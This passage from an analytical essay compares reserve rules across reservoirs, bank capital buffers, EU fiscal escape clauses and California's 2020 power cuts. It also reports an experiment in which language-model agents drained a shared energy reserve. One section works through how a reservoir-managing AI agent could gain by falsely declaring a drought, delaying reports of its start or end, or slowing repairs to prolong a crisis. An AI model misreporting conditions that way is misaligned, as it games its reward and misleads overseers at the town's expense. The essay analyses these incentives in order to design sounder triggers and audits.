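The first month's bonus no longer affects the choice, and neither does the second month's if the suspension continues, but the agent still counts every bonus it would lose after the suspension ends.

| Months of suspension | Bonuses still lost per unit | Release if v exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.41 | 5.41 |
| 1 | 2.11 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 4.82 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 4.05 |
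| 8 | 0.39 | 3.39 |
| 10 (until rain replaces the unit) | 0 | 3.00 |

A one-month suspension leaves the threshold at 5.11, so the agent still refuses to release water that would prevent 5 points of harm. A two-month suspension lowers the threshold to 4.82, and the agent releases the water. The agent would need a six-month suspension to release water for a use worth 4 points. Only a suspension that lasts until rain replaces the released unit removes the distortion completely.

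For a suspension of the bonus to encourage spending, the agent must expect it to last when deciding whether to release reserves. Suppose the bonus is suspended this month, and each month the suspension has some chance of continuing into the next but does not return once it ends. The agent releases a unit worth 5 points if that chance is above about 28%, but a unit worth 4 points only if it is above about 86%. A designer who reviews the suspension every month and keeps extending it may therefore get much less spending than one who promises the same total length at the start.

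How long the suspension lasts matters more than when it starts. If the agent knows that the suspension will begin next month and last until the unit is replaced, it loses only this month's bonus and its threshold is 3.30, which is far better than under an immediate one-month suspension. The ECB research that Abad and Garcia Pascual cite fits this pattern, since banks increased their lending more when they thought lower requirements were permanent.

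A suspension also reduces the agent's total reward. An agent with 80 units in the reservoir loses 24 points for each month of the suspension, whatever it does with the water. If it supplies the measurements that trigger the suspension, it has a reason to report a drought late. The designer can avoid this by continuing to award the bonus during the crisis, based on the stock the agent held beforehand. The agent then receives 24 points a month whether it keeps 80 units or releases 40, and the thresholds in the table stay the same. However, an agent that predicted a drought would have an extra reason to fill the reservoir before the designer recorded its level.

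Neither version separates good uses from bad ones. The agent that valued a stored unit at 1 point instead of 3 withheld water from the golf course only because of the bonus. If the bonus were fully suspended during a drought, that agent would sell water to the golf course, a use worth 2 points. Suspending the bonus therefore removes the safety margin when mistakes about λ may do the most harm.

A target level can move in the same way. Suppose the agent is penalized for every unit below a target of 60. The designer could lower the target to 20 when a drought begins and raise it by 5 units a month after the drought ends. The agent could then spend down to 20 without an immediate penalty, and would have eight months to refill the reservoir to 60. But an agent that looks ahead would count the penalties it expects while the target is rising, so raising the target quickly would discourage spending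 from the start of the drought.

### Whether a falling target weakens preparation

If the target falls in every crisis, a holder may see less reason to build a reserve beforehand. This objection is weaker the more the holder benefits from the reserve in other ways.

The reservoir agent gains from preventing harm. At the start of a moderate drought, a stored unit is worth 5.41 points if the bonus continues, because the agent keeps the unit and collects the bonuses. If the designer suspends the bonus until the rain comes, the unit is worth 5 points, because the agent releases it. The suspension therefore reduces the agent's incentive to store that unit beforehand by about 8%. In a severe drought, the suspension makes no difference, because the agent would release the unit and prevent 50 points of harm either way.

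If an agent cares only about the bonus, the designer can also easily offset the loss. If droughts take up one month in ten, suspending the bonus in those months reduces its average from 0.3 to 0.27. Raising the bonus to 0.33 in normal months brings the average back to about 0.3. But the agent would then hoard more in normal months and pass up more good uses of the reserve.

The objection is stronger for banks. Suppose a bank must hold 12.5% capital, expects to lose 2 points in a bad recession, and keeps 14.5% so that it will still meet the requirement. If it becomes confident that the authority will release 2.5 points of the requirement in any recession, it can hold 12.5% and still meet the lowered requirement after its losses. Banks would then enter the recession with 2 points less capital, and the release would have replaced capital they used to hold voluntarily. A higher requirement in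 normal times could make up for this, which is another argument for a positive countercyclical rate.

Under Saporta's general payout limits, shareholders would have less reason to welcome a release, because they would know it brings a ban on dividends. But the ban would also apply to banks that had prepared well, which would lose one of the rewards for their caution. Her proposal leaves the limits on individual banks in force outside a crisis, which should preserve some of the incentive to build capital in normal times.

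Real banks that expected a generous release of the buffer might pay out more, but the simulation by Minnella and colleagues cannot show whether they would, because it rules out this response. Its banks pay no dividends until their capital ratio exceeds 10.5%, even when the requirement is only 8%, on the assumption that banks prepare for later increases in the buffer.

A holder keeps more of its incentive to prepare if the target depends on conditions it cannot influence. If the designer suspends the bonus whenever the reservoir is low, an agent that wasted its water in spring gets relief for its own mistake. If the suspension depends on rainfall across the region, the careless agent gets the same relief as a careful one but has less water to release, so it misses 5 points of prevented harm for every unit it wasted. Electricity prices work similarly, because an owner whose plant has frozen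 in a shortage earns none of the high price paid to owners whose plants are ready.

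## How to tell justified spending from erosion

When a rule lets a holder spend its reserve in a crisis, someone has to judge whether the holder spent it well, and the size of the remaining stock is not enough to judge by. Suppose two towns, Ashby and Corley, each have a reservoir that falls from 10 units to 4 in a year, and a unit kept for a later drought is worth 3 points on average in both towns. Ashby releases its six units during a drought, and each prevents 5 points of harm, so the town gains 6 × (5 − 3) = 12 points. Corley has no drought and spends its six units on uses worth 2 points each, such as washing the streets, so it loses 6 × (3 − 2) = 6 points.

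In practice, λ rises as a reservoir empties. The table gives each unit its own λ but keeps the average at 3.

| Unit spent | λ | Ashby's gain (v = 5) | Corley's gain (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 2.1 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| 3rd | 2.7 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| 4th | 3.3 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| 5th | 3.9 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 6th | 4.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | −6 |

Corley was right to spend its first unit but lost by continuing. Ashby was right to release all six units and to stop there, because a seventh would have been worth 5.1 points if kept. Judging a drawdown therefore requires looking at the last units spent as well as the average.

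### Five tests

A judge who knew v and λ for every unit would need no other test, because erosion means spending units whose v is less than λ. But λ is a forecast and v is often uncertain, so a judge also needs less direct evidence.

Some guidance on telling justified spending from erosion comes from government budgeting. Many countries limit deficits and debt but have an escape clause that lifts the limits in an emergency. In *Fiscal Rules, Escape Clauses, and Large Shocks*, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recommends that such a clause name a limited set of triggering events outside the government's control, specify who can activate it, and set a timeline for returning to the limits. In *Fiscal Rules and Escape Clauses*, a set of IMF slides from 2020, Medas adds that the size of the deviation should be linked to policies directed at the crisis.

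Three of the tests in the table come from this guidance, and the other two follow from earlier examples. The guidance is about governments and banks, so using any of the tests to judge an AI agent is an inference.

| Test | Data needed | How it can fail | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an independent measure show a shock? | Rainfall, regional unemployment or another measure that the holder cannot influence | Unrelated spending may coincide with a real shock, and a new kind of crisis may not affect the measure | IMF |
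| Did v exceed λ? | An estimate of the harm prevented and a forecast made before the spending | Nobody can observe λ, and the holder may bias the forecast | Inference from the spending rule |
| Where did the resources go? | A record of spending and an estimate of what the holder would have spent anyway | The holder can spend the reserve on an approved use and divert other money | Medas, Saporta |
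| Is there a credible path back? | A timetable, a source of funds and progress reports | A wasteful holder may rebuild quickly, and a justified drawdown may be irreversible | IMF |
| What happened over several episodes? | Reserve levels before each shock and spending in calm periods | Shocks are rare, and the right level may change | Inference from repeated drawdowns |

Hindsight makes it hard to compare v with λ. Suppose a stored unit has a 6% chance of being needed in a drought, where it would prevent 50 points of harm, so λ is 3. If the town keeps the unit, there is a 94% chance that it will prevent no harm. Auditors who judge by results will therefore usually conclude that a cautious town was hoarding. They need the town's forecast from before it decided, and other forecasts to compare it with, because a town that wants to spend has a reason to predict few droughts.

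Being able to refill a reserve is weaker evidence that spending it was justified than it seems. If heavy rain refills Corley's reservoir in spring, the town still took an unnecessary risk over the winter. And if Ashby's water had prevented 50 points of harm per unit, releasing it could have been right even if the town could never replace it.

Comparing reserves across several crises can reveal a decline that is hard to see in any one of them. For example, a bank that rebuilds only half its buffer after each crisis may have a good reason for every drawdown and still enter each new crisis with a smaller reserve. The decline could still be sensible if the danger were falling too.

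Collecting enough episodes can take a long time. If a holder correctly predicts a 2% chance of a shock each month, there is still a 13% chance of seeing none in 100 months. More than eight years without a shock would therefore be only weak evidence that the holder had exaggerated the danger.

### Where the resources went

A real shock, such as the 2007–09 crisis, is not enough on its own to justify a drawdown. According to Saporta, some global banks paid out capital early in the subprime mortgage crisis, which left them weak when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. An independent measure would have shown a crisis while the banks' capital was falling, but the capital they paid out neither absorbed losses nor supported lending.

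Automatic payout limits would not stop a bank from paying capital to its shareholders after a regulator releases a buffer. Suppose a bank has €100 million of risk-weighted loans and €12.5 million of capital, exactly the amount it needs to avoid the limits. If the regulator lowers that threshold from 12.5% to 10%, the bank can pay its shareholders €2.5 million without triggering the limits, leaving it with less capital to absorb losses and no new loans to show for the release.

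Saporta proposes restricting payouts by all banks during such a release, which would close this route in advance. She says that similar restrictions early in the pandemic were unpopular partly because investors could not have predicted them from the existing rules, so writing them into the rules should help. She would also make the restrictions no longer or broader than the shock required.

Without a general restriction, records of new lending can mislead because money is interchangeable. Suppose a bank planned to keep €2.5 million of profit to support new loans. After the release, it uses the released capital to make the same loans and pays the profit to shareholders. Its accounts could show that all the released capital went into lending, although it lent no more than it had planned. To detect this, a regulator must estimate what the bank would have lent without the release, much as an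 impact penalty needs a baseline.

A payout restriction makes the estimate less important, because the profit has to stay in the bank. But it cannot ensure that the bank lends to the firms that need credit most. The bank might hold on to the capital or lend more to safe borrowers who could easily have borrowed elsewhere.

### Who declares an emergency

A government's reserve is its unused capacity to borrow. A country with low debt can usually borrow heavily in an emergency, and budget rules are meant to protect that capacity in normal times. The European Union added escape clauses to its rules in 2011. It suspended the usual limits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and restored them only at the end of 2023. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and high energy prices had replaced the pandemic as the main reason for keeping the limits suspended.

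Many other governments used escape clauses in the pandemic. In the IMF working paper *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, Davoodi, Elger and colleagues (2022) found that the clauses gave governments room to respond to the health crisis. But they also found that the rules had not prevented a large and persistent rise in debt, and that governments had great difficulty bringing debt back within its limits after exceeding them.

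This evidence is about how governments return to their limits after a crisis, not whether the emergency spending was wasteful. Support for hospitals and wages may have prevented more harm than the same borrowing could prevent later. But a government that enters each crisis with more debt than the last is like the bank that rebuilds only half its buffer. Davoodi and colleagues also report benefits from a good record of following the rules, so a country that keeps exceeding its limits may lose more than borrowing capacity.

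The EU also has a national escape clause for individual countries. According to the European Commission, the Council of the EU had activated it for 16 of the 27 member states by late 2025. Each could exceed its recommended spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP over four years if the excess was related to increases in defence spending.

This arrangement includes several of the safeguards in the IMF's guidance. A government cannot activate the clause alone, the relief has a limit and an end date, and the money has a stated purpose. But the Council consists of ministers from the member states, so governments that want relief help decide whether others receive it. The clause covers only increases in defence spending, but if a government had already planned an increase, the relief may free money for other uses.

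The stated purpose soon broadened. In June 2025, the European Fiscal Board (2025), an independent body that advises the Commission, said member states should use the flexibility only for defence. In 2026, the Commission decided to let countries use some of it for energy. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility that would be granted to EU countries* gives the amount as 0.6% of GDP over 2026–28. The board's chair, Pieter Hasekamp, accepted that defence had been a clear emergency but found the justification for energy less obvious. Estonia and Latvia had already used their full 1.5% and could now exceed it.

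Wars had disrupted energy supplies, so there was a serious reason for the second use. But investment in a safer energy system will be useful in almost any year, so an escape clause that covers it no longer separates emergencies from normal times. The European Fiscal Board has also noted that authorities interpret national escape clauses broadly. It sees early signs that some governments increase their planned spending when growth is better than expected, which is when they could be rebuilding their capacity to borrow.

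A 2026 survey by the Network of EU IFIs, which represents national budget watchdogs, found that watchdogs in countries using the clause appeared more worried about debt and deficits than those elsewhere. Most watchdogs considered defence the main risk to public finances, particularly once the temporary relief expires. The clause may not have caused the greater worry, because countries with greater defence needs or weaker finances may have been more likely to request it.

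### Gains from a false or prolonged crisis

An AI agent can have a similar reason to stretch the definition of a crisis. Suppose an objective subtracts 0.3 points a month for each unit a reservoir is below its target of 60 units. The target drops to 20 in a drought. The agent holds 60 units, and a golf course could use 20 of them at a benefit of 2 points each. As in the earlier golf course example, the agent estimates that a stored unit is worth 1 point when it is worth 3.

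In normal times, the penalty prevents the sale because each unit sold would add 2.41 points of penalties over the ten months until rain replaces the water, for a net loss to the agent of 1.41 points per unit. If the agent can declare a drought and keep it in force for ten months, the penalties disappear. Its expected gain is then 1 point per unit, or 20 in total, while the town loses 20 points because the water was worth more in the reservoir.

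The agent also has a reason to delay reporting the end of a real drought. If the reservoir is down to 40 units when the drought ends and the target goes back to 60, the agent loses 6 points a month until the water returns. It avoids that loss for each month it delays the report. A suspended bonus creates the opposite incentive, which is to delay reporting the start of a drought.

Punishing false reports works only if the designer catches enough of them. If audits detect one false drought report in ten, the fine has to exceed 200 points to outweigh an expected gain of 20. A fine that large could also make an honest agent wait until it was certain before reporting a real drought, which would delay the first releases of water.

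A trigger that the agent neither reports nor controls, such as regional rainfall, is safer, although rainfall would not reveal a burst pipe or a contaminated river. Even accurate measurements are not enough if the agent can influence the crisis itself. For example, if the target stays low while a pumping station is out of service, an agent responsible for repairs can keep it low for longer by working slowly.

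### A shared reserve that language models emptied

In a July 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, four copies of a language model drained a shared energy reserve although no crisis had been declared. The prompt had warned them that heavy use could reduce the group's future capacity.

Each run lasted 24 rounds, though the agents did not know this. In every round, an agent had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus energy by day and needed 10 kWh at night. That left a shortfall of 2.75 kWh per agent, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started at 30. With S as the stock, K as the capacity and r as the refill rate, it refilled each day by

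r × S × (1 − S/K).

The reserve refills fastest when it is half full and stops refilling when it is empty. In the scarcest main condition, r was 0.611, so the reserve could gain at most 9.17 kWh a day, while demand was 11 kWh a day. The researchers ran this condition ten times for each model. They counted a reserve as effectively empty if it held no more than 0.5 kWh at the end of a night.

| Model | Early requests, relative to the fastest refill | Runs that emptied the reserve | Average round when it emptied | Average backup energy per run |
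|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.04 | 10 of 10 | 19.8 | 16.8 kWh |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.48 | 9 of 10 | 17.0 | 39.7 kWh |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.11 | 10 of 10 | 14.3 | 28.4 kWh |

The agents faced no shock. Demand was constant, and the refill rate was low from the start and stayed low. Temporary scarcity can justify running down a reserve until conditions improve, but the agents were using a limited stock to cover a permanent shortfall.

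The comparison of v with λ also points to erosion. To calculate the benefits of electricity service, the researchers counted each kWh of backup energy from the utility grid as a loss of 1 point and each kWh of demand that an agent chose to cut as a loss of 0.5. If the group leaves one more kWh in the reserve overnight, it has

1 + r × (1 − 2S/K)

more kWh the next night. With 15 kWh in the reserve, this comes to 1.31 kWh. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra energy is worth 1.24 times as much as using one kWh now, if it meets the same kind of need. Ignoring wear on the storage, the group does better to wait another night whenever the stock is below about 27 kWh.

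A single agent has a weaker reason to wait, because all four can draw on whatever it leaves. The researchers calculated that, at a discount factor of 0.90, a planner acting for all four agents would still preserve the reserve, but agents who considered only their own service would drain it. In these calculations, impatience was enough to cause depletion only when the agents ignored the harm to one another.

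How much the agents lost by emptying the reserve depends partly on how many points they would have lost by preserving it. To hold the reserve near 30 kWh, the group would have had to cut demand by about 1.83 kWh a round, losing 0.92 points each round and 22 over the whole run. The GPT agents lost only 16.8 points on average from using backup energy, before counting any demand they cut, so emptying the reserve may not have left them worse off within the 24 rounds. But once it was empty, they would lose at least 5.5 points a round from the full shortfall of 11 kWh unless they put energy back, so two more rounds would have been enough to erase any gain.

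The energy supplied the agents with electricity, as intended, so a check on where it went would have found nothing wrong. Refilling went much worse, because an empty reserve could refill only if the agents contributed some of their own surplus, and they did not restore it in any run.

The reserve ran low across repeated runs, so the result was not an accident of one run. It also ran low when the researchers made the refill faster and raised demand in proportion. But the experiment did not put one group through repeated shocks, so it does not show whether the agents would have learned from their first shortage.

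Greater reasoning effort helped one model, Gemini, keep its reserve closer to the most productive level. Its shortfall from that level, averaged over the run, dropped from 45.5% to 10.2%. Grok's shortfall barely changed, and GPT's rose from 39.4% to 46.3%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cannot tell whether the agents depleted the reserve because they planned poorly, misunderstood how it refills or failed to coordinate. Each cause would need a different remedy. A bonus for maintaining the reserve might have discouraged the overuse, but the researchers did not test one, and it could have made the agents hold back too much energy during a temporary shock.

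### Cutting power to keep a reserve

In August 2020, California's grid operator cut off electricity to hundreds of thousands of customers while keeping generating capacity in reserve. This resembles the taxi driver's refusal, except that spending the reserve could have caused a much larger blackout.

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid in about 80% of the state, reviewed the event with the state's utilities regulator (CPUC) and energy commission (CEC). Their *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) reports that CAISO generally has to keep reserves equal to about 6% of demand, which was roughly 2,800 megawatts at the peak on 14 August. Some of the reserve is "spinning", meaning the generators are already running and can respond automatically. The rest must be available within ten minutes.

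At 2:57 that afternoon, a gas plant producing 475 megawatts failed, and CAISO used its reserves to replace the lost power. It then had trouble getting back to 6%. It began to count customers whose power it could cut within ten minutes as part of the reserve, first about 500 megawatts and later 1,000. But these customers could not replace the spinning reserve, because cutting them off was not automatic.

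By early evening, solar output was falling quickly and demand was still high. All available generators were running. At 6:38 pm, CAISO declared its highest emergency level and ordered utilities to cut 1,000 megawatts of demand in two stages. It began restoring power about an hour later. The next evening, it ordered another cut of 500 megawatts, which it cancelled after 20 minutes when wind power increased. The federal energy regulator's *California Heat Events Inquiry Presentation* (FERC, 2020) gives the same account of the second cut.

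The cuts affected about 492,000 customers on the first evening and 321,000 on the second. Some outages lasted much longer than the operator's orders. Pacific Gas & Electric, the utility with the most affected customers, had less than ten minutes' warning and had to send workers to operate switches by hand. Its customers lost power for about 150 minutes on the first evening and 90 on the second.

The operator was guarding against the sudden loss of a large power source. The largest in California is usually either the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant or the Pacific DC Intertie, a major transmission line. If one fails, demand exceeds supply and generators across the grid begin to slow. Spinning reserves can make up the difference within moments. Without enough of them, automatic equipment disconnects customers, and generators may shut down to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. CAISO, CPUC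 and CEC warn that such a collapse could have destabilized the whole western grid.

An example shows how small the risk of a collapse could be and still justify the cuts. On the first evening, customers lost up to about 2,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. Suppose that a collapse would have cut off 40,000 megawatts for ten hours, a loss of 400,000 megawatt-hours. Keeping the reserve was then worthwhile if spending it would have raised the chance of a collapse by more than

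2,000 / 400,000 = 0.5%.

If the collapse had spread across the West and cut off 160,000 megawatts for the same length of time, the threshold would have been about 0.13%. A long blackout also does more harm per megawatt-hour than a short one, because water pumps and hospital generators may eventually fail. The true thresholds were therefore probably lower.

Nobody has published an estimate of the actual probability, but it was higher than on a normal evening because wildfires were threatening the Pacific DC Intertie and other major lines on 14 August, and neighbouring systems had little power to spare. WECC's *August 2020 Heatwave Event Analysis Report* (2021), from the body that oversees reliability on the western grid, says that several other operators were one equipment failure away from cutting off customers.

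The strongest doubts are about the amount of spinning reserve. A regional standard had required at least half of the minimum reserve to be spinning, but this rule had not been in force since 2017 because of a trial. WECC found that one operator, which it does not name, was still following the rule during the heatwave, and warned that this could rule out other ways of meeting the reserve requirement. If that operator was CAISO, some of the power cuts may have been avoidable, even though keeping a reserve was right.

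Operators also disagreed about what they could use the reserve for. The standard lets them hold less than the minimum for an hour after an event that requires the reserve, such as the failure of a power plant. Some were unsure whether they could also use it to cover an ordinary shortage during an emergency. WECC recommended a guideline, which would at least let operators settle the question before they had to decide whose power to cut.

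California's larger mistake came before the heatwave, when it planned only for the hour of highest demand. Planners aimed for capacity 15% above the forecast peak, with 6 percentage points for the operator's reserve and 9 for plant failures and unusually high demand. On 15 August, the system needed only 13.3% at the peak, but less than an hour later, in the early evening, spare capacity ran out as solar output declined, and the operator had to cut power. With more capacity available after sunset, the state could have met demand without touching the operator's reserve.

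The results cannot show whether the operator was right. The wind picked up 20 minutes after the second cut began, so spending the reserve for those 20 minutes might have done no harm. But at 6:28 pm, the operator did not know the wind was about to pick up, and it had just seen wind output fall by 1,200 megawatts in an hour.
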